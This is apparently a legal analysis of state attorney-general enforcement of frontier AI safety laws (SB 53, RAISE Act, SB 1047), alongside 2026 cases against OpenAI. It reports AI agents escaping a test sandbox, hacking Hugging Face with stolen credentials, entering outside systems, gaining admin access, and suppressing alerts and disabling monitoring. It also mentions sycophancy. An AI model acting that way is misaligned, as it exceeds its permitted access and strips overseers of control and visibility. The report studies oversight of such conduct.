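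The current Court is less willing to let states sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana complained that federal officials were arresting fewer immigrants than the law required and that this cost the states money. Eight justices agreed that the states lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, relied on the principle that nobody has a legally recognized interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else, and warned that states can't easily sue over a federal policy's indirect costs. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, suggested that lower courts stop using the idea of special solicitude.

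So if Congress told a federal agency to enforce AI safety duties and the agency did nothing, California probably couldn't force it to act. But *Texas* does not stop California from enforcing its own law against a developer, and state law can incorporate a federal standard. SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois let state officials designate federal incident-reporting rules that a developer may follow in place of the state's. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also violates state law. The law firm Akerman points out that the Illinois attorney general could then enforce a federal requirement even if the federal government did not.

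### The three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply their main duties to the same large frontier developers. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) contains California's penalty section. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set out those states' terms.

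| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report with each new model; send the state summaries of risk from internal use; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no materially false safety statements | The same, but with 72 hours to report incidents; also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
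| Who may sue for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Private right of action | None for the safety duties; certain employees may sue over retaliation | None | None under the act |
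| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

In New York and Illinois, a state agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

Older descriptions of the RAISE Act give much higher penalties. PYMNTS, a business news site, lists $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but New York repealed and replaced that version in 2026. The earlier version also prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The current version and the California and Illinois laws don't. An attorney general can therefore sue under these laws only if a developer has failed to follow its framework, has a missing or inadequate document, didn't report an incident, made a false statement or, in Illinois, missed an audit,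 and not merely because its model is too dangerous to release.

New York's attorney general is slightly better placed to challenge vague frameworks. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" each one, so New York's attorney general could argue that a framework full of generalities is itself a violation. Illinois's attorney general can find out about problems more easily, because developers must send their incident reports directly to the attorney general. In California those reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York they go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which only has to consider passing them on.

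The penalty sections do not mention injunctions, so an attorney general who wants a court to make the developer add a safeguard will probably have to rely on a more general law. All three acts leave other laws and remedies in place.

### One broken promise and no victim

Suppose that in 2028 a developer promises in its framework that, before each new model is released, an outside evaluator will test the model's ability to evade monitoring. The developer releases a model without the test but claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework. A journalist notices 30 days later. The developer then arranges the test, the model passes, and nobody has been hurt.

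To win a penalty for breach of the framework, the attorney general must prove that:

- the company is a large frontier developer;
- its framework was in force and required the test for this model;
- the company released the model without the test.

The attorney general would probably have to show only that each of these is more likely than not to be true, the usual standard in a civil case. He doesn't need to prove that the company meant to break its promise, or that the missing test put anyone in danger.

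Harm could still affect the size of the penalty, because all three laws make the amount depend on the "severity" of the violation and none defines that term. A company that skipped a test would say the violation was trivial if the model later passed. The attorney general would answer that the company didn't know the model would pass when it released the model. The attorney general's argument seems better, since luck shouldn't reduce a developer's penalty, but a judge might well reduce it anyway.

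The company's best defense may be that it had already changed its framework. All three laws give a developer 30 days to publish a material change. The company could claim it had dropped the test internally before the release, then publish the change on the last day. It isn't clear whether a change takes effect before publication. The attorney general would want dated internal records showing when the company decided to drop the test.

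The maximum penalty depends on how the court counts violations:

| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the release | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| One each for the missed test, the inaccurate report and the false statement | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| One for each day without the test | 30 | $30 million | $88 million |

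The New York and Illinois figures assume that every violation after the first carries a penalty of up to $3 million, even in the same lawsuit. For 30 violations, the maximum is $1 million + 29 × $3 million = $88 million. If the higher amount applies only after a court has penalized the company, the maximums would be the same as California's.

Counting each day as a separate violation is the hardest approach to defend under SB 53. A neighboring California law on AI transparency, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, expressly counts violations this way, but SB 53 does not. A judge could infer that the Legislature omitted daily counting on purpose. The New York and Illinois laws support the same inference because they impose daily penalties for missing disclosure statements but not for failing to follow a framework.

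Counting three violations is more plausible, though the company would object that the state was punishing one mistake three times. The company could also avoid the penalty for the false statement by showing that it reasonably and honestly believed the test had taken place. If all three states sued and each counted three violations, the maximum total penalty would be $17 million. That is 3.4 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

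A developer might also challenge the law itself in court. Writing before Illinois enacted SB 315, Akerman expected challenges based on free speech, vagueness and interstate commerce, but thought the law was likely to survive. It requires companies to describe their own safety procedures rather than take sides on a contested political question. Some of its terms, such as "meaningful human oversight", are still undefined. Elon Musk's xAI had already sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, although Akerman thinks political pressure might have led to the repeal anyway.

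### Suing over a false safety promise

The false statement in that example could cost the developer much more under ordinary consumer law than under SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. Courts can count many violations in one case. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted 275,195 violations of two consumer laws, largely by counting communications with patients and doctors, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. A California appeals court excluded some conversations because the state had not proved what was said in them, but it upheld about $302 million in penalties.

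If a court counted a developer's false safety claim as a separate violation for each of 100,000 California customers who received it, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. No court appears to have counted an AI company's safety claims this way, and a judge could set a much smaller penalty per violation. Still, the possible total is large enough that a developer might worry more about the consumer law than about SB 53.

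Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general must show that the statement was likely to deceive people, but not that anyone relied on it or lost money. That law does not contain SB 53's exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements. The attorney general can also ask for an injunction, as can district attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities. The local prosecutors can't collect SB 53's penalties, but they could make the same unlawful-practice argument as a private group.

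Deception law is much weaker against a developer that promises little. A company that openly announces it has dropped a safeguard has not deceived anyone about it, and a general claim to "take safety seriously" is very hard to prove false. The statement also has to matter to the people who hear it, and most chatbot users have never read a system card. It is easier to argue that the statement matters to a clinic that wants to connect a model to its patient records.

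New York's attorney general can also sue over unfair and abusive practices under a 2026 law, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*. Private suits are limited to deception. Courts are to interpret "unfair" and "abusive" consistently with federal law, under which a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. That could cover a dangerous release even if the developer had deceived no one, but the attorney general would have to show how likely the injury was.

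### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the right to health or safety. California law requires it to affect an entire community or a considerable number of people. The concept is old and has never been limited to accidents that have already happened. For example, courts could treat a store of gunpowder in a crowded neighborhood as a nuisance because it might explode. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the hazard.

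*People v. ConAgra* (2017) shows how powerful that remedy can be. Several California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors decades earlier. The appeals court upheld an order requiring three of the companies to pay into a fund to deal with the paint in houses built before 1951. The money was meant to prevent future poisoning, and the court distinguished it from damages for past injuries.

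Lead paint was already on the walls, however, and doctors knew what it did to children. An attorney general who sued over a missing AI safeguard would first have to show that the model was dangerous without it. In the example above, the model passed its test, so the state would have almost no nuisance case even though the company broke its framework. Bonta's claim against OpenAI is much stronger because OpenAI's agents had already entered other organizations' systems. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

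Some courts also refuse to apply nuisance law to products. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it feared that manufacturers could become liable for almost any social problem connected with their products. California's courts have been more willing to apply nuisance law to products. Bonta's case may also avoid this objection because it concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models more than what it sold. The objection would be a greater risk to a claim about a released model.

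### Investigative subpoenas

An attorney general can demand a company's records before having a case. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court accepted that state officials may investigate because they suspect a violation, or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. The law must authorize the inquiry, the demand must be reasonably specific, and the records must be relevant. This power is useful before an injury because a missing safeguard may be visible only in a developer's internal documents. In the example, subpoenaed records could show when the company decided to drop the test.

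A subpoena can also cover risks that have not yet led to an incident. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta said he was asking about "cybersecurity incidents and risks".

If a company refuses to comply, the attorney general has to ask a court to compel it, which takes time. The company can object that a demand is too broad or asks for privileged legal advice. A subpoena can produce records and sworn answers, but it doesn't make a company run new safety tests. Even a company that cooperates may provide incomplete information. The Los Angeles Times reported that when Bonta's office sued, it said the full extent of the problem was still unknown because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions".

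### What OpenAI promised as a charity

Attorneys general also supervise charities, which has given two of them unusual influence over OpenAI. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to develop AI "for the benefit of humanity". The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains that California law therefore required it to devote its resources to the public interest. Charities exist to benefit the public, but individuals usually can't sue to protect a charity's assets, so the attorney general does it for them. He can act before anyone is injured if he has evidence that the charity is misusing its assets or neglecting its purpose.

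OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit had its headquarters in California and was incorporated in Delaware, so both states' attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the plan. In October 2025, Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement that she did not object. In return, OpenAI made several commitments about safety:

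- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company and appoints its directors.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

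Unlike the three state laws, these commitments affect who decides how cautious OpenAI should be and what those people may consider. If OpenAI released a model after the committee told it not to, or if its directors overruled a safety concern to protect profits, Bonta could allege a breach before the model hurt anyone. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing a POLITICO report, describes California's agreement as binding.

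The agreements would be much harder to use against a bad decision that followed the right procedure. If the committee had reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex and accepted OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with", the company could have kept its promises to Bonta even if it broke its safety framework. The commitment not to choose profit over safety would also be difficult to enforce without internal emails or a witness, because directors rarely write down that they made that choice.

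Outsiders have little power to enforce the agreements. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition of nonprofits has asked Bonta to examine whether OpenAI's governance and its adherence to the commitments provide enough independent oversight. The coalition is not a party to the agreement, so it depends on him to act.

The charity power also gives attorneys general little control over other frontier developers. Google, Meta and Anthropic did not begin as charities, so they never needed an attorney general's approval for a similar restructuring. Even with OpenAI, the two states had the most influence while the company was waiting for their decision. If Bonta now wants stricter commitments, he will have to win them in court or negotiate them when OpenAI next needs something from him.

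## What have attorneys general done about frontier developers so far?

Attorneys general had already acted over what chatbots do to their users, but they took little public action over the dangers of frontier models themselves until the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code in its systems. KQED reported that the campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. The Associated Press reported that the agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

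Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. He also writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Nobody was reported injured, but another company had suffered an intrusion, whereas the February argument over GPT-5.3-Codex involved no victim.

### The August letter and Alabama's subpoena

On August 3, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that the group, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the intrusion. They also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it could run them safely. This demand concerned future risk, but a letter cannot compel a company to comply. Three weeks later OpenAI had not responded, according to an Alabama spokesperson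 quoted in AFP's *US state probes OpenAI over rogue AI hack*.

Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall then issued a subpoena, which he announced on August 24 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Marshall is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, and whether it poses "an ongoing risk of substantial harm" to Alabama's citizens. The 14-page order demands the name of every employee involved in the intrusion or in the testing that led to it. It also covers OpenAI's safety protocols and all the damage the hack caused, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*.

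AFP calls Marshall's investigation of OpenAI the first known state investigation into whether an AI system's attack on another company can violate consumer protection law. That law is a little awkward to apply here, because the agents attacked Hugging Face's servers and did not mislead Alabama consumers. Marshall would probably have to rely on what OpenAI told its customers about its safeguards. He can't use California's SB 53, because only that state's attorney general can seek penalties under it.

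On November 18, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said she had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over a similar problem, the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She declined to name the banks or the other companies, and NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* mentions no charges or specific statute.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

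Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. According to Shopifreaks, he said he was also watching the wider industry's compliance with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not name SB 53. Around October 1 he subpoenaed OpenAI, which had disclosed about a week earlier that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

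OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but the California Attorney General says the company responded with only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta sued on November 16, about six weeks after serving the subpoena and four months after the attack. The lawsuit gives him another way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other before trial.

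His claim under the Unfair Competition Law is mostly about past conduct. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He wants OpenAI to pay penalties and give up its profits from the violations, and both remedies depend on violations that have already happened.

The public nuisance claim concerns harm further in the future. Bonta argues that a loss of control could threaten any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection. He adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. The *Clapper* plaintiffs could not rely on that kind of expense, but Bonta can, because he doesn't need Article III standing.

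He still relies heavily on past incidents to show how great the risk is. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one case, he says, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

The caption of the lawsuit leaves out SB 53, possibly because the attack on Hugging Face does not fit the act's category for loss of control. But Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, OpenAI may have had to report the episode to the state even though nobody was injured.

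Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly by arguing that a breach of it was an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but he could then seek only that law's smaller penalties. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the judge counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order to change how it tests models could easily matter more than the penalty.

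### The letter to Congress

In September, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. The California Attorney General's Office said the coalition was responding to "critical cyber safety incidents at multiple frontier AI labs" and to insiders' warnings about the pace of development. The letter suggests that the attorneys general did not think existing law was enough, though it gave them no new powers.

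The request carries some risk for the states, because a federal law could preempt their own. Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, so he presumably wants federal rules in addition to California's.

### Florida's attempt to stop new models

Florida has asked for the broadest order about future models, but its case began with past injuries. In April, the state opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six others.

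On June 1, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman, the first such suit by a state. He alleged that they had released ChatGPT to the public, including children, despite warnings about its risks. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* lists self-harm, violence and the collection of children's data among the problems he described. His office cited its authority to enforce the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and common law "in the public interest", and said it had determined that the suit served that interest, as the act requires.

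In September, a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court. The ruling concerned the state's consumer protection claims, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Other states that sue OpenAI under their own consumer laws can expect it to try to move their cases to federal court too, and this ruling should help them resist.

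On September 28, Uthmeier filed a 39-page motion for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, he asked the court to:

- stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval;
- stop it from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- restrict its collection of data from children under 13;
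- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, or claiming human attributes that it lacks;
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Most of these requests respond to harms that users have allegedly already suffered. *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), in the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports that the motion cites advice to minors about suicide, dangerous drug combinations and help with planning a mass shooting.

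The ban on developing new models is mainly about future risk. To support it, Uthmeier cited the Hugging Face attack and other cases in which OpenAI's agents had entered outside systems, including government websites. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that some of this happened without OpenAI's knowledge. Uthmeier also quoted Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, who accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He then cited the industry's own calls for government action, writing that OpenAI and Altman had asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

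Uthmeier can ask for such an order because Florida law lets his office sue in the public interest. He doesn't have to identify a particular Floridian whom a future model is about to injure. A worried resident who asked a federal court for the same order would face all the same problems as the woman in Ohio.

The order would go well beyond the three state laws on frontier models, none of which requires a company to get outside approval before developing a model. La Nación, citing Bloomberg Law, describes Uthmeier's request as a form of prior authorization for new models. He is asking a judge to impose something close to a licensing system on one company by injunction.

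OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". A Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished in October mentions the motion but no ruling, and none appears to have been reported by mid-November.

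### Investigations about users and children

Other state cases against OpenAI have little to do with frontier safety. On June 12, a month before the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed the company. New York and Colorado took part, according to two people who spoke to The Indian Express. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the subpoena covered advertising, user engagement, health data, and the treatment of minors and older people. It also covered "deep learning models" and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The request about deep learning models might reach some safety records, but the investigation mostly concerns how OpenAI treats its users.

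Montana filed a similar lawsuit on October 14. Attorney General Austin Knudsen alleges that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT was safe, and also relies on the state's privacy law for children under 13. Cat Country 102.9's *Montana The Latest State to Sue ChatGPT for Endangering Kids* lists seven other states with similar suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia. OpenAI has said it built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

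Some of these cases ask for changes that would protect future users. But even if the states won every case, OpenAI could comply by changing its chatbot and marketing, without making its internal tests any safer.

### How many cases began before any harm

None of the main public actions clearly began before something had gone wrong:

| Start in 2026 | Action | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
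| January | California investigates xAI | xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of people without their consent |
| April | Florida opens a criminal investigation of OpenAI | The Florida State University shooting |
| June | Florida sues OpenAI and Altman | Alleged harm to ChatGPT users and others |
| June | A group of states subpoenas OpenAI | Reports of children harming themselves after using AI |
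| August | Fifteen states write to OpenAI, and Alabama subpoenas it | The Hugging Face attack |
| September | California investigates OpenAI, then sues in November | The Hugging Face attack |
| By October | Montana and seven other states sue OpenAI | Alleged harm to children and deception of users |
| November | Arizona opens a criminal investigation | The apparent entry of AI agents into banks |

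The xAI case shows that California can act quickly once there are victims. Bonta announced the investigation in January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter the same month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

Arizona comes closest to acting before an injury. Mayes described possible ongoing violations, and NDTV reports no losses to any bank or customer. But she was responding to what looked like a real intrusion, not to a developer's failure to follow its safety framework.

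The attorneys general of Alabama, Florida and California acted after the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody and was far smaller than the catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent. By that standard, they acted early. But everyone could see that accident, and the next dangerous model might cause a catastrophe without such a warning.

Attorneys general have also relied on visible accidents in choosing which companies to pursue. Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their systems took unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, according to Scripps News, but no attorney general appears to have sued either company over those actions. OpenAI therefore has some reason to complain that California has singled it out. Still, the Hugging Face attack was a sensible place for Bonta to start, and he has said he is monitoring the rest of the industry.

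No penalty under a frontier safety statute had been publicly reported by mid-November. That isn't very surprising, because only California's law was in force, and it had been for less than a year. Some early action may also have gone unreported, because Bonta's office generally won't confirm or deny investigations. If it had quietly persuaded a developer to add a missing safeguard, outsiders might never find out. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex gave the office a chance to enforce SB 53 before anyone was hurt, but nine months later the office had announced no action on it.

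## Why was California's Frontier Model Division dropped, and what took its place?

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division in California that could have examined a complaint like the Midas Project's. The Division would have read what developers told the state about the safety of their models and advised the attorney general about possible violations, but it could not have sued anyone. Wiener removed the Division from the bill in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill a month later.

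### The Division's first form

SB 1047 required much more of developers than SB 53 does, including a written safety protocol before training began and the ability to shut a model down. It also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as Wiener introduced it, placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state government's computer projects. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, the Division would review developers' annual certifications, issue guidance and safety standards, accredit outside auditors, publish anonymized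 incident reports and advise the attorney general on potential violations. It would also draft model jury instructions, help the Legislature with AI bills and host confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices.

At this stage, a developer would have had to decide before training a model whether it could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities, and certify its answer to the Division under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't rule them out, it would have had to implement the Division's guidance, along with federal guidance and industry best practices.

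In April, CalChamber (2024) complained that the new body had an "ambiguous and ambitious purview". The description was fair, since the body would have written standards, advised prosecutors and drafted jury instructions from inside a department with a quite different job.

### Under the Board of Frontier Models

In June, lawmakers moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency, the parent of the Department of Technology, and put it under a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three of the five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia. The Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would choose the other two. None of the members had to be an expert in AI safety.

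The Division also gained the power, starting in 2027, to change by binding regulation how much computing power brought a model under the law. It could not change the separate condition that the computing cost more than $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system.

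By July, the Division had lost some of its influence over developers. It no longer accredited auditors, and developers only had to "consider" its guidance. But under the July 3 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), it would still have received a great deal of information:

- a copy of each developer's safety protocol, and any changes within 10 business days;
- a certification of compliance every year, and within 30 days of a new model's release, signed by a senior officer under penalty of perjury;
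- a report of any safety incident within 72 hours.

The Division would have published an annual summary of its findings from the certifications and described the kinds of AI incident that might justify a state of emergency. The bill gave it no power to inspect a developer, test a model, impose a fine or stop a release.

### The August amendments

On August 15, Wiener announced amendments that removed the Division. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, wrote that the change answered people who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Calvin then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so this is a supporter's account. He said that the Division's three most important functions would pass to the Government Operations Agency. The other duties went to the attorney general or disappeared:

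| Division's duty in July 2024 | Who had it in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Update the computing thresholds | Government Operations Agency |
| Issue safety guidance | Government Operations Agency |
| Issue guidance for auditors | Government Operations Agency, as binding regulations |
| Receive certifications and incident reports | Attorney general |
| Publish findings from the certifications | Nobody |
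| Publish anonymized incident reports | Nobody |
| Advise the attorney general on potential violations | Nobody |

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine. Members had to include specialists in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as two academics with AI expertise. The agency's regulations and guidance could not take effect without the Board's approval. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, which would have made the seat reserved for the AI industry harder to fill.

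The amendments strengthened a few other parts of the bill. They moved the start of annual independent audits up from 2028 to 2026, though the agency had until January 2027 to issue its rules for auditors. Developers also had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, which would have helped watchdogs do some of the review intended for the Division. But the bill asked the Board's experts to approve rules, not to check whether a particular developer had followed them.

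### What a specialist regulator might cost

The Division would probably have cost less than a commission proposed more recently to oversee certain frontier AI companies, because the commission would have been a full regulator. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on the budget, estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. By comparison, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) put the state Department of Justice's costs under SB 53 in the low millions a year.

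Cost to taxpayers was a weak reason to drop the Division, because the July text let it charge developers fees to cover its reasonable expenses. The final bill contained no such fees. The industry could also have afforded tens of millions of dollars a year, since a model was covered only if its computing power cost at least $100 million. The concern about overhead makes more sense as a worry about paperwork and delay.

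### Penalties before any damage

The August amendments also changed when the attorney general could act. Until then, he could have sought a penalty for any violation, even one that had done no damage. The July text capped the penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later violations. He could get a court order to modify, shut down or delete a model only if it had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

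The final bill reversed this. It allowed a penalty against a developer only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It removed that condition for court orders.

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, then skips a test that its safety protocol requires. The model turns out to be harmless.

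| | SB 1047, July 2024 | SB 1047, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $20 million | None, unless skipping the test posed an imminent risk | $1 million |
| Court order to run the test | Not available without harm or imminent risk | Available under ordinary rules | Not mentioned |

The final version of SB 1047 was therefore weaker than SB 53 on penalties before harm, even though people usually describe SB 1047 as the tougher bill. The attorney general could have argued that a violation was a "threat to public safety" even without imminent danger, but Calvin described the amendment as requiring actual harm or imminent danger.

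The attorney general could still have asked for a court order. Calvin wrote that California courts grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable". That bar may be somewhat lower for the state. The California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a government body seeks a preliminary injunction under a law that expressly provides for one, and shows that it will probably win the case, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

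A court order can make a developer run a missing test, but it costs the company little more than the test and legal fees. A developer that expected only an order could skip the test, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and run it if a court required it. A $20 million penalty would have made skipping the test not worth the risk.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic had asked for similar changes in a July letter to Wiener, offering to support the bill if he amended it. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions would prevent an AI catastrophe, so detailed requirements might force developers to spend time on the wrong ones. It wanted the law to focus on companies that caused actual catastrophes, and to let courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. It also proposed eliminating the Division, since the state would have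 much less to enforce before a catastrophe occurred.

Calvin said the amendment on penalties addressed concerns about "premature enforcement". Critics replied that enforcement after a catastrophe comes too late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025) quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on both dangers. Acting early on limited evidence might produce useless measures, but waiting for better evidence "could leave society unprepared".

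Anthropic was right that the science was immature. Two years later, OpenAI still had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Officials therefore had good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but this doesn't justify excusing a company that ignores its own plan. SB 1047 mostly let developers choose their own precautions, although it required the plan to meet a general standard of safety. Anthropic would have kept some enforcement before harm occurred, including against companies that failed to implement their plans. The final bill arguably weakened enforcement more than Anthropic had asked, because it removed the penalty for failing to implement a plan unless there was harm or an imminent risk.

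### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He mainly objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and called for "severe consequences for bad actors". He didn't object to the Board or to the attorney general's powers.

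SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also covers only the largest models. It drew on a report by experts he had convened after the veto, who recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. They also wanted a way to update the law's thresholds as the technology changed, and even to replace computing power with another measure.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have created no specialist regulator. It would have given several of the Division's functions to the attorney general, who would have received incident reports, published a yearly summary and updated the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. Independent auditors would have checked each year whether developers were following their own protocols. These audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

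By September, lawmakers had removed the audits and the attorney general's power to change the definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed both changes among several concessions to the bill's opponents. The bill now directed incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

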